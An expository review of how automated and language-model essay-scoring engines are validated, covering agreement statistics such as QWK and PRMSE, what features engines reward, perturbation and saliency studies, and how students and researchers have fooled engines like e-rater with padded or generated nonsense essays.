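Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that the 0.70 threshold is used because an engine at that level accounts for roughly half the variance in marks (0.70² = 0.49). The other half is error. If marks out of 20 have a standard deviation of 4, predictions that correlate at 0.70 with a marker's marks will typically miss them by nearly three marks. That may be acceptable for a single question on a long test, but it is a large error for an exam that consists of one essay.

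The degradation rule stops a developer from claiming success with a QWK of 0.72 on a task where two people reach 0.90. The SMD limit catches AI marks that are higher or lower than human marks on average. With the same standard deviation of 4, an average gap of up to 0.6 marks would pass. These limits are conventions, and nobody derived them from the harm a wrong mark does to a student.

ACT (2023), an American testing company, applied the 0.10 rule to its engine CRASE. Of 165 combinations of essay task and scoring dimension, 151 (92%) met the rule. The 14 that failed are a reason to check each task separately, since a student given one of the affected tasks doesn't benefit from the engine's performance on the others.

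### Allowing for error in the human marks

All these statistics treat the human mark as correct, so careless marking makes a good engine look worse. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues measured this effect by simulation in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020). They generated correct scores for 10,000 imaginary answers, added random error to simulate human raters of varying quality, and compared one engine with different pairs of raters. The engine's marks correlated at 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed poorly with each other, and at 0.86 with the average of two who agreed well. A developer applying the 0.70 rule would have rejected the engine in the first case and approved it in the second.

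Comparing the engine's agreement with human raters to the agreement between two raters did not solve the problem. The engine's agreement was higher by about 0.05 when the raters were good and by about 0.30 when they were poor. When Loukina and colleagues ranked several simulated engines by this difference, known as degradation, some near-perfect engines ranked below mediocre ones that had been compared with different raters.

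They recommend a statistic called the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE). Let M be the engine's mark for an essay, and T the average mark the essay would get from an unlimited number of markers. Then

PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

where E stands for the average over essays. An engine that always predicts T exactly gets 1, and one that gives every essay the average mark gets 0.

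We can't observe the true score T, but we can estimate marker error by having two people mark a sample of the essays. Suppose human marks have a variance of 16, and two markers' marks correlate at 0.75. Then the variance of T is 0.75 × 16, or 12, and the other 4 is marker error. If the squared gap between the engine's mark and a single marker's averages 7, then 4 of that is the marker's error and 3 is the engine's. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 3/12, or 0.75. Without the correction for marker error, the result would be 1 − 7/16, or 0.56.

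This works only if the markers' errors are random. If every marker favours neat paragraphing, that preference is part of T, and reproducing it raises the engine's PRMSE. T also covers only one essay, whereas the true score of classical test theory covers all the essays a student might have written. A high PRMSE therefore does not show whether the student would do as well on another topic.

There is no settled threshold for PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one by adding noise to an engine's marks for a picture-description question from an English test for schoolchildren. The engine's original PRMSE on this question was very high, at 0.986. They then checked how many of 11,532 students would be placed in the same one of the test's four performance levels as under human marking. On a shortened test, where this question supplied 8.7% of the available marks, 98.8% of students were placed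 in the same level using the engine's original marks. With enough noise to lower the PRMSE to 0.46, that fell to 90.0%.

They suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum, and a higher one where the engine's marks make up more of the total. In a one-essay exam the engine supplies the whole mark, so 0.70 would be far too lax. They also mention a question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. A developer who reported only the traditional statistics would have had no reason to re-examine that question.

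### The 2012 competition and its critics

The Hewlett Foundation's 2012 public contest, in which one entrant did well by counting commas, was part of a larger project called the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). In another part, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared commercial engines on eight sets of answers from American state tests and concluded that the engines produced marks similar to those of human markers. The finding got wide publicity, and some reports said that computers could now mark essays as well as people.

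Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that the data did not support this. Shermis and Hamner had compared the engines with a final mark based on two readings, but had compared human readers with each other. A final mark based on two readings usually contains less random error than a single reader's mark, so it was easier for the engines to match. Perelman also pointed out that half of the eight sets were short responses to a reading passage rather than ordinary essays.

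Loukina and colleagues later supported his first objection by reproducing the effect in a simulation. They also note that correlations between human markers in the ASAP data ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the essay set, which makes a single overall comparison of engines with humans hard to interpret. The engines are now outdated, but researchers still use the essays to test language models.

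### Language models against human markers

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most studies above 0.30 but many below 0.70. Studies that reported correlations instead found values from 0.05 to 0.91. Li and colleagues chose not to calculate an overall average because the studies measured and reported agreement so differently. They conclude that the evidence does not yet show agreement good enough to support using these models for essay scoring.

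Single studies could vary nearly as much as the whole collection. One found QWKs from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Li and colleagues put the variation down to four causes:

- The studies covered different students, languages and tasks. Most concerned language learning, and only seven used essays written to show knowledge of a subject.
- Researchers used different models, settings and instructions, and did not always describe them.
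- Some reported only their best result, while others gave an average or a range.
- The human marks varied in quality, so low agreement could be the markers' fault.

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and detailed rubrics and sample essays seemed to help. Those two models dominate the collection, and both are long out of date, so the lower end of the range is weak evidence of what a current model could do. But better models remove only part of one cause. Researchers can still choose their best result, and the human marks are no more reliable.

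Agreement also tended to be higher on standardised collections such as ASAP than on ordinary classroom work. Li and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that the model was trained on the ASAP essays and their marks, which have been online since 2012. A school would do better to test an engine on its own unpublished scripts.

Instructions can matter as much as the model. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes using GPT-4o to score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a rubric, sample answers and human oversight, kappa was between 0.731 and 0.754. When the researchers removed both the context in the instructions and the human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance. Because they changed both at once, the result does not show which mattered more.

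In one study, a DeepSeek model behaved much like the engine that always gives a 2. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models mark 67 psychology projects at an Italian university, each about 2,500 to 3,000 words long. The human marks averaged 26.34 out of 30 and the DeepSeek model's averaged 26.79, but the correlation between them was close to zero. The model gave nearly everyone about 27, and its marks had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 2.17 for the human marks.

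The test was not entirely fair to the models. The DeepSeek model was built for mathematical proofs. Two people had marked each project, but nobody had recorded who gave which mark, so there is no way to tell how well the markers agreed. If they agreed poorly, no model could have matched their marks much more closely.

### LanguageCert's staged study

Evidence from a working exam is more useful than evidence from a public collection, because the scripts and markers are the ones the engine will work with. LanguageCert, which runs English tests, is collecting such evidence in three phases. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports the first phase.

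The engine combines measures such as sentence length and vocabulary diversity with a fine-tuned language model. Coniam and colleagues ran it on scripts from 2,394 candidates for an academic writing test, each of whom had done two tasks marked out of 32. On both tasks, its total marks had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human marks. Agreement was lower on organisation and coherence (about 0.75) than on grammar, vocabulary and fulfilling the task (all above 0.80).

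The engine's average was within half a mark of the human average, but its marks were less spread out. On the first task the human marks ran from 1 to 32 and the engine's from 4 to 28. Statistical prediction normally narrows the spread, because when the evidence for a mark is weak, predicting closer to the middle gives smaller errors on average. This hardly affects candidates in the middle, but the best writers could not get the marks they had earned, and the weakest would get a few too many. LanguageCert could stretch the engine's marks to match the human spread, though that would not improve its ranking of the candidates.

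The engine differed from the human mark by enough to require a chief examiner's review on only about 1.5% of scripts, whereas two human markers differ that much on about 10%. As Coniam and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favours the engine because the human mark was the final one, after double marking and any review had settled disagreements between markers. They do not say whether any of the scripts had also been used to train the engine, which would inflate its agreement with the human marks.

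The second phase will compare the engine with several independent markers on the same scripts, and the third will examine how it marks different groups of candidates. Coniam and colleagues call the first phase a foundation, which is more accurate than calling the engine validated. The first phase shows that the engine usually ranks candidates much as the exam's own process does. It also revealed two things to investigate, the narrow spread and the weaker marks for coherence.

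### Why close agreement does not settle validity

An engine that agrees closely with every marker could still share the markers' faults. One such fault, which Palermo mentions in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in marks that come from something other than the skill being tested. ETS recommends checking the human marks by having markers think aloud as they apply the rubric and by comparing their marks with other good measures of the same skill.

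High agreement can also hide errors that always affect the same students. An engine might match the human mark exactly on 900 of 1,000 essays, but give the other 100 students two marks too few out of 20 because they write in a style it handles badly. If marks have a standard deviation of 4 and these students are otherwise like the rest, QWK is about 0.99 and the SMD is −0.05, so the engine easily passes every threshold. But a student in that group who deserves 13 gets 11, and misses out on a certificate that requires 12. A second marker or a resit may correct a human marker's one-off error, but if the same engine marks the student's resit, she is likely to lose the two marks again.

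An engine may give the same marks as human markers for different reasons. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* points out that an engine fitted to human marks usually doesn't apply the rubric directly. Barkaoui and Woodworth add that engines may use different criteria from human markers or weight the same criteria differently.

ETS describes a social studies test on which students earned points for presenting evidence accurately. The scoring engine worked mainly from sequences of letters and words, plus a few keywords such as "Declaration of Independence". Students who know the history tend to use the right phrases, so such an engine can agree well with markers. But a student could put the right phrases into a false statement, and this problem would show up in the agreement figures only if enough students in the sample had done so.

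### Whether human marking is any better

Defenders of engines have a good reply, which is that schools already rely on human marks that are far from perfect.

| Assessment | Agreement between human markers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP essay sets | Correlations from 0.63 to 0.85 | Loukina and colleagues |
| Picture description in a school English test | Correlation of 0.82 | Casabianca and colleagues |
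| Texas state tests | Same mark on 63% to 75% of answers | EdTech Chronicle |
| Massachusetts teacher licensing tests | Same mark on 67% to 77% of answers | MTEL |
| LanguageCert academic writing | About 10% of scripts need a chief examiner's review | Coniam and colleagues |

ETS reports that on two essay tasks, one from TOEFL and one from the GRE, its engine e-rater agreed with a human marker more closely than two human markers agreed with each other. This can happen when an engine's marks contain less random error than a single marker's. For example, if two markers' marks correlate at 0.64, each marker's correlation with the average of all possible markers is the square root of that, 0.80. An engine that correlates at 0.90 with the same average will correlate at 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72, with a single marker, which is higher than the 0.64 between two markers. An exam board choosing between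 this engine and one hurried marker could reasonably choose the engine, at least if it cares only about predicting the average mark that markers would give.

But if human marks are too unreliable to defend, matching them is weak evidence that an engine grades well. Loukina and colleagues also showed in a simulation that an engine can most easily beat the agreement between two markers when those markers are least reliable.

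Agreement between human markers also depends on how clear the scoring rules are. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* reports that clearer rules raised agreement by up to 30%. One of the improved rules reads, "Response includes the required concept and provides two supporting details". Markers are unlikely to disagree about whether an answer has two details, and the rule should also be easier for an engine to apply. Such a rule probably improves the scoring of short factual answers. In an argumentative essay, though, a student who gave one decisive reason would score lower than a student who gave two weak ones, even though the marker and the engine agreed on both scores.

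## Whether the marks cover the skill being assessed

Agreement with markers does not show what an engine measures, so a school or exam board has to list the parts of the skill and then check which of them affect the marks.

### What e-rater measures

The ability to argue in writing has at least seven parts. In the essay on closing the main street to cars, the student has to make a claim (the town should close the street), give evidence for it (takings rose when a nearby town did the same), and reason from the evidence to the claim, which includes answering the objection that the nearby town has a bigger car park. She also has to organise the essay, address an audience such as the town's shopkeepers, write accurately, and choose a style that suits the occasion.

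ETS's e-rater is useful to compare with this list because ETS has published what it measures, while its early rivals mostly kept their features secret. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure vocabulary, one by how rare the words are and the other by how long they are. Another two compare the essay's words with those in essays on the same topic that markers had placed at each of six score points.

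The remaining two features concern organisation and development. A program divides the essay into introduction, thesis, main points, supporting ideas and conclusion. The organisation feature compares these elements with a five-paragraph template, in which each of the three middle paragraphs has a main point and a supporting idea. A missing element lowers the value, but a fourth main point does not raise it. The development feature is the average length of the elements.

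| Part of the skill | What e-rater V.2 measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether a passage looks like a thesis | Whether the thesis is clear and the essay sticks to it |
| Evidence | Whether main points have supporting passages, and how long these are | Whether the evidence is true and relevant |
| Reasoning | Nothing directly | Whether the reasons support the claim and the objections get an answer |
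| Organisation | Closeness to the template | Whether the order suits this argument |
| Audience | Nothing directly | Whether the essay would persuade its readers |
| Accuracy | Rates of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics | Errors that produce ordinary-looking pairs of words |
| Style | Faults such as repetition; rarity and length of words | Whether the words suit the purpose |

The two features that compare an essay's words with those of other essays don't fully capture its content, because they ignore word order. "Closing the street would help shops and hurt drivers" gets the same values as "closing the street would hurt shops and help drivers". These features also supplied only 15% of the total weight on average. Organisation and development generally had the highest weights, so an essay that makes one argument thoroughly could do worse than one that makes three weak points.

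Attali and Burstein found that scores from one fixed set of weights agreed with markers about as well as scores from weights fitted to each question. Agreement with markers is therefore little help in deciding which weights are right, even though the weights determine what a mark means.

E-rater can still rank ordinary students well. Attali and Burstein used pairs of essays from almost 2,000 school students to estimate that e-rater's marks would correlate almost perfectly with human marks if both were free of random error. Good writers tend to be good at most of the seven parts, so an engine can rank students well without measuring all seven. The construct underrepresentation matters most for students whose skills are uneven, such as one who reasons well but makes many mistakes in her second language.

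### Essay length

Attali and Burstein mention, without giving figures, a common finding that an engine that uses only essay length can agree with markers almost as well as markers agree with each other. They conclude that close agreement on single essays is not enough to validate an engine. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, uses the same point to argue against automated scoring altogether. The relation between length and marks varies in strength, and it was fairly weak in Page's essays.

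Length is partly relevant, because a student with more reasons needs more words to explain them. It becomes a source of construct-irrelevant variance when extra words earn marks without adding to the argument, even if the student didn't pad on purpose.

Essay length still affects E-rater V.2's features, although word count isn't one of them and its designers tried to keep them relatively independent of length. To avoid rates of zero, the engine adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words. A flawless 200-word essay therefore has an error rate of 1/200, or 0.005, while a flawless 400-word essay gets a better rate, 0.0025, only because it is longer. Organisation is based on the number of elements in an essay, and development on their average length. Multiplying the two gives roughly the essay's total length, so together these features carry much of the information in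 a word count, at least until the essay has all the elements in the template.

An exam board can check how much of its engine's agreement with markers depends on length by calculating a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely the two sets of marks would agree among essays of the same length:

r(EM, given L) = (r_EM − r_EL × r_ML) / √[(1 − r_EL²)(1 − r_ML²)]

Suppose the engine's marks correlate at 0.75 with a human marker's and at 0.80 with length, and the marker's correlate at 0.70 with length. Controlling for length, the partial correlation between the engine's marks and the marker's is 0.19/0.43, or 0.44, so much of the original 0.75 came from length.

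### Gaps in the task and the rubric

Some of what the marks leave out is missing from the test itself, whether or not an engine scores it. Condon (2013), in *Large-Scale Assessment, Locally-Developed Measures, and Automated Scoring of Essays*, argues that large-scale writing tests measure too little of what specialists mean by writing, and that nobody should use them for admissions, placement or classroom assessment. He prefers assessments that institutions develop for their own students. Even a perfect engine would not solve this problem, because a 45-minute essay contains no evidence of how well a student revises or uses a library. Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What automated analyses of corpora can tell us about students’ writing skills*, suggest studying the process of writing as well as the finished essay, which software could make easier.

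Rubrics have gaps too. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, by Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, reviews 46 studies from January 2022 to October 2025 in which researchers used language models to mark argumentative essays. The studies drew on 29 collections of essays, whose rubrics named 82 different traits. Favero and colleagues sorted the traits using a theory of argument quality, allowing a trait to fall into more than one category. On average, 86% of a collection's traits concerned rhetorical effectiveness, mostly clear language and good arrangement, while only 5% concerned logical cogency, or whether the premises support the conclusion.

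These percentages describe the rubrics, and an engine might respond to reasoning even where the rubric doesn't mention it. Researchers can't test this by measuring agreement with human marks, because these collections contain hardly any marks for reasoning. One explanation for the imbalance is that 19 of the collections include essays by people learning English, whose teachers had good reason to concentrate on language. Trait names are also unreliable. Nine collections have a trait called "content", but in one it covers only whether arguments are complete and on topic, while in another it also covers whether they are clear and supported by details.

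Of the 24 studies that reported quadratic weighted kappa, 14 found values above 0.60. Only ten of the 46 studies examined which features influenced the marks, and five reported that marks followed surface features of the language rather than the quality of the argument. Favero and colleagues conclude that current systems do not model reasoning well enough for high-stakes use. Forty of the studies used models from OpenAI's GPT family, mostly outdated versions, but using newer models does not fix the rubrics.

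### Relating marks to text features

Because a language model has no readable weights, researchers have to infer what it gives credit for. One method is to measure several features of each essay, have experts rate its reasoning, and fit an equation to the engine's marks:

engine's mark = b₀ + b₁(length) + b₂(error rate) + b₃(rated reasoning) + remainder

Researchers then fit the same equation to the markers' marks. If b₁ is larger and b₃ is smaller for the engine than for the markers, the engine gives more credit for length and less for reasoning.

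In *Validating Generative AI Scoring of Constructed Responses with Cognitive Diagnosis* (Kim, 2025), ChatGPT-5 marked 500 persuasive essays by American tenth-graders on a scale from 2 to 10. In a separate session, it answered 35 yes-or-no questions about each essay. A statistical model used these answers to estimate which of five skills each essay showed: content, organisation, grammar, vocabulary and mechanics. The gap in average mark between essays that showed a skill and essays that did not was largest for vocabulary, and Kim concludes that vocabulary was especially influential.

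These scores suggest that ChatGPT-5 gave vocabulary no more weight than human markers did. Of the 164 essays that showed the vocabulary skill, 154 also showed the other four skills, so comparing essays with and without it largely means comparing all-round good essays with the rest. It is fairer to compare those 154 with the 39 essays that showed every skill except vocabulary. ChatGPT-5 gave the two groups averages of 7.49 and 6.82, a gap of 0.67. Human markers gave them 7.64 and 6.90, a gap of 0.74.

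Strengths in writing usually occur together like this, so it is hard to separate their effects with any regression. The method also detects only the features that someone has thought to measure. In Kim's study, ChatGPT-5 both marked the essays and filled in the checklist, so a bias towards unusual words could have affected the marks and the checklist alike, a further weakness that she partly acknowledges.

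### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment can separate features that normally occur together. Researchers change one thing in an essay, have the engine mark both versions, and average the difference in marks over many essays. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) did this with eight kinds of edit in *Beyond Agreement*. The table shows the results for seven of them on 1,100 TOEFL essays, on a scale from 1 to 5. The engines were a version of BERT fine-tuned on 9,900 marked essays and GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions but no marked examples.

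| Edit | Change in BERT's mark | Change in GPT-4's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.92 |
| Misspell words | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| Swap words within sentences | −1.26 | −0.80 |
| Make the language more elaborate | +0.42 | +0.66 |
| Simplify the language | −0.69 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle sentences across the whole essay | −0.01 | −0.29 |

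BERT's marks agreed with human marks far better than GPT-4's did, with a QWK of 0.74 compared with 0.38. However, putting an essay's sentences in random order barely lowered its mark from BERT. BERT was sensitive to the order of words within a sentence, which had little effect on PEG's marks. Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on a few hundred marked essays, came close to BERT's agreement with human marks while still responding to their edits much as a rubric would require. A developer may therefore not have to choose between agreement with human marks and coverage of the skill being assessed.

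They regard the language models as closer to the rubrics, because their marks responded to all three of the qualities tested: correctness, complexity and organisation. The marks did respond to all three, but putting an essay in random order lowered its mark by only 0.29, while elaborate wording raised it by more than twice as much. The imbalance was greater with Meta's Llama 3 70B. Elaborate wording raised its marks by 1.19 points, and shuffling the whole essay lowered them by 0.19.

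It is doubtful that the elaborate versions deserved a higher mark. In an essay from their second collection, a student wants to save money "so that i can open my own personal store". In the elaborate version, the student will work hard, "thereby enabling me to inaugurate my own boutique". Wang and colleagues count a higher mark for such a change as correct because the rubrics ask for a broad vocabulary, but many teachers would prefer the original wording. Human marks for the edited essays would have shown how much each mark should change, but the study has none. GPT-4 Turbo also both wrote the elaborate versions and marked them.

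The experiment did not cover claims, evidence or reasoning. Wang and colleagues left content out because they could not change it without also changing the language. The experiment proposed earlier for the school-leaving exam, which swaps good reasons for bad ones, would keep this problem small, especially if human markers also marked both versions.

### Tracing a mark to single words

*Integrated gradients* is a saliency method that estimates each word's influence on a mark. It starts from a blank text and moves in small steps towards the real essay, both represented as numbers. At each step it measures how strongly the mark responds to each word, and the total over all the steps is that word's contribution.

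Singla and colleagues applied this method to a BERT-based engine in 2023. Wang and colleagues report that most of the contributions came from very common words, such as "the", and from symbols that are not words. The engine seemed to treat an essay as a "bag of words", meaning that its scores depended on which words the essay contained but not on their order. Wang and colleagues' own results contradict this, since swapping words within sentences lowered an essay's score by 1.26 points under BERT.

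A likely reason for the conflict is that the method assigns credit to words one at a time, whereas qualities such as coherence depend on how words combine. The method also requires access to the engine's internal calculations, which the providers of most commercial language models do not allow. Where an exam board has access, saliency is most useful for finding possible problems to test. If a student's name or a page heading appears to contribute heavily to the mark, the board can check by deleting it and marking the essay again.

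### Marking trait by trait

A single mark can hide which parts of a skill an engine marks badly. Researchers can check this by having the engine mark each part separately and comparing its marks with human marks for the same part. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues did this in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2026) for six aspects of reasoning in 500 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Seven graduate students rated the essays on a five-level scale for each aspect. The best engine was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model fine-tuned on some of these essays and tested on others.

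| Aspect of reasoning | Same level as the human marker | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesising several sources | 78% | 0.74 |
| Using facts and opinions | 49% | 0.56 |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | 50% | 0.41 |
| Drawing conclusions | 61% | 0.38 |
| Using counterarguments | 47% | 0.32 |
| Evaluating the strength of evidence | 77% | 0.23 |

Krippendorff's alpha is another chance-corrected measure of agreement, and its 0 and 1 mean the same as for QWK. For strength of evidence, the engine gave the same level as the human on 77% of essays, but 73% of essays were at a single level and the engine mostly gave that one. The good result for synthesising sources is also less impressive than it looks. In 91% of essays the student cited one source or none, so the engine mainly had to detect citations.

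More worryingly, removing the descriptions of the levels from the instructions lowered alpha over all six aspects only from 0.606 to 0.599. The engine had evidently learned to predict the levels from marked essays with little help from the criteria, so it could have been relying on proxies for the skill. When marking one essay on exploring Venus, it gave too much weight to the number of citations and missed contradictions in the conclusion.

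Peczuh and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which reached an alpha of 0.49 with instructions alone and 0.54 with examples. Both scores are below the 0.6 they had set as sufficient for human markers, which is already a lenient standard. They did not test later models, which may do better.

An engine that gives a separate mark for each trait may not be judging each trait separately. Two of the studies in Favero and colleagues' review found a *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises the marks for every trait. For example, an engine might give an essay a high mark for reasoning because the essay is fluent. To rule this out, researchers need essays that are strong on one trait and weak on another.

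### Asking the engine for its reasons

A prompted language model can write a justification for each mark, which researchers can compare with a human marker's. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven models mark emails that 30 American college students wrote in Chinese. They turned each justification into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the *cosine similarity* between each model's list and the human marker's, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction.

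For six of the seven models, the justifications were less alike on average when the marks matched than when they differed by one point, although Hua and colleagues conclude the opposite. Similarity was 0.57 when the marks matched and 0.62 when they differed by one point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.45 and 0.46 for GPT-4o. For one of the six models, the second figure comes from a single email. With so few emails, the safest conclusion is that a similar justification was no guide to whether the marks agreed.

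Similar wording is a poor test of similar reasoning. Before comparing the justifications, Hua and colleagues removed common words using a standard list that includes "not", so "the ideas are connected" and "the ideas are not connected" would have become identical. The marker whose justifications served as the standard had also prepared the models' instructions and some of their examples, which could have made the models' wording more like the marker's.

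In a better test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo comment on essays before and after an edit, then asked three trained people to work out from the comments alone whether the essay had changed. The comments revealed the change for every essay whose language had been made more elaborate, but for only 20% of essays whose sentences had all been shuffled. Wang and colleagues point out that the originals were often badly organised too, so the comments may have criticised the organisation of both versions.

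Two studies support the earlier warning that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its mark. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo gave its mark before its comments, so the comments could not have influenced the mark. Peczuh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a justification for each level that a human had chosen. If a model can justify somebody else's mark, a plausible justification is little evidence of how it arrived at its own. A justification can still suggest an experiment, however. If the stated reason for a low mark is that the essay's evidence is weak, researchers can add good evidence and see whether the mark rises.

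### AI judges at No More Marking

No More Marking uses *comparative judgement*, in which a judge chooses the better of two pieces of writing and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. By April 2026, the company had been using AI judges alongside human ones for about a year. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that an AI judge and a human judge chose the same piece of creative writing 82–83% of the time, compared with about 85% for two human judges. Christodoulou is the company's director of education and Wheadon is its chief executive, so they are assessing a service they sell.

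Children's results correlated from one session to the next about as well under AI judges as under human judges. In Australian schools, the AI judges' results also showed writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected. Both findings are encouraging, but an engine that counted words might produce similar results, because older children tend to write more and a child who writes a lot this term will probably write a lot next term. The company could settle this by reporting how often its AI judges agree with humans when the shorter of two pieces is better.

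After each assessment, Christodoulou also reads the best essays, the weakest essays and those on which the AI and human judges disagreed most. She finds that most of the large disagreements come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. However, studying these disagreements cannot reveal a preference that the AI and human judges share.

### Whether a machine has to understand an essay to mark it

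Attali and Burstein concede that automated scoring systems do not read and understand essays as people do. This leads to what Page and Petersen called the "humanistic objection", that a computer can never appreciate an essay as a person can, so people should reject its judgements out of hand. Attali and Burstein think this may be the hardest objection to answer.

A college that uses a certificate in written argument cares whether the holder can argue, so an engine's lack of understanding matters only if it affects the marks. A thermometer can measure a fever without understanding it because it responds to heat itself. An engine with no access to meaning has to rely on proxies for good reasoning, so the objection that it does not understand essays is most useful as a prediction that it will fail on those where the language is good and the reasoning bad. For e-rater V.2 the prediction follows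 from the design, since none of its ten features depends on whether a reason supports the claim.

The prediction is much less safe for current language models. The leading models of late 2026 can follow a long argument and find a flaw in it, whether or not this counts as understanding. But a model that can assess reasoning may not do so every time it marks. If the rubric gives most of its points for language, or the model has learned from markers who skimmed, its marks may still depend on fluency. Replacing the good reasons in an answer with bad ones would show whether they do.

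Human markers should take the same test as the engine, because a tired marker might also miss a bad reason in a fluent paragraph. Christodoulou and Wheadon mention the possibility that human markers are as much of a "black box" as AI. If an engine noticed more of the bad reasons than markers did, its lack of human understanding would be poor grounds for rejecting its marks.

Christodoulou nevertheless wants people to stay involved, because students should learn to write in ways that "other humans appreciate". This argument does not depend on what machines can do. If the skill being assessed includes persuading an audience, then readers' responses help determine how good an essay is, and an engine can only predict those responses. Readers' tastes change, so somebody has to keep collecting their judgements to check the predictions.

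## How students can raise a mark without better work

Developers usually fit and check their engines on essays whose writers expected a human reader. Once students know that software will mark their work, and roughly what it gives credit for, they can produce the features it rewards without having the skill those features are meant to indicate. *Gaming* means raising a mark by methods that do not improve the skill being assessed. For example, a student who writes "some people will object" and then changes the subject is gaming the engine, while one who starts answering objections because the engine gives credit for it has learned something.

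### Why a proxy stops working

Suppose an engine gives length a weight of b:

mark = b × L + everything else the engine measures

L is the essay's length, counted in standard deviations above or below the average, so its weight, b, is the number of marks added for each extra standard deviation. b is positive because longer essays in the training set tended to be better. Suppose b is 1.5 marks out of 20 and a standard deviation is 100 words. A student whose essay would have got 11 adds 100 words that repeat her points in different language. Her argument is no better, but L rises by 1 and her mark rises to 12.5, which is enough for a certificate that requires 12.

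The model's weight on length accurately summarized the old essays, in which longer essays tended to be better. That correlation doesn't show that adding words improves an essay, but the model still rewards the extra words, so a student who pads can get a higher mark than a better writer who does not.

The usual agreement statistics could miss students padding their answers to gain marks. Suppose the engine's marks and the human markers' marks both have a standard deviation of 4 and correlate at 0.80. One student in five then starts padding, which adds 1.5 marks to the engine's score and nothing to the markers'. If the padders are otherwise like everyone else, the correlation falls only to 0.79. The engine's average rises by 0.3 marks, which adds less than 0.08 to the standardised mean difference. An engine that comfortably met the usual thresholds before the padding would still meet them.

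### The e-rater challenge

ETS tried to fool e-rater before using it in the GRE. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to trick the engine. According to ETS's summary of the study, 27 people wrote essays, including students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE tasks, the researchers asked them for one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer had intended, also marked the essays.

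E-rater gave too high a mark to 26 of the 30 essays designed to get one. Six of these marks were only half a point above the readers' average, which ordinary disagreement could explain. The other 20 were at least a point too high on a scale from 1 to 6, and three of them were too high by three points or more. Only 10 of the 24 attempts to get too low a mark succeeded. Over all 63 essays, the two readers' marks correlated with each other at 0.82, but e-rater's marks correlated with theirs at only about 0.4. On ordinary GRE essays, a later version of e-rater correlated with a reader at between 0.76 and 0.80.

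Some writers copied the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a few words changed. This was the crudest trick and among the most effective. Others rambled or reasoned badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Outside the laboratory, FairTest, an American group that campaigns on testing, says a school student in Virginia got the top mark from an ETS engine for an essay that opened with one sentence repeated over and over, although his other seven paragraphs may have been good.

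ETS responded by having e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human readers. This dealt with repeated paragraphs, but e-rater V.2 still had no feature to detect bad reasoning in complex sentences. Powers and colleagues, who had tested an early version of e-rater, warned against relying on it alone in high-stakes tests.

### BABEL and ETS's detector

In 2014 Perelman, the MIT critic of the Hewlett competition, set out with three undergraduates to show that a meaningless essay could get a high mark. As Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, they wrote the program in four weeks, meeting once a week, and based it largely on the features that ETS had published for e-rater V.2. Given one to three keywords, BABEL produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words.

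Perelman paid to submit BABEL essays to ETS's practice service for the GRE. All 38 essays for which he reports marks got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. One of those 16 contains the claim that "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Length helped, since 14 of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman made the long essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones. The service rejected at least one submission, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

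ETS reproduced the problem on a large scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. E-rater gave most of them a score of 4 or 5. A newer version, with added features for coherence and grammar, gave many of them lower scores, but those scores were still far too high.

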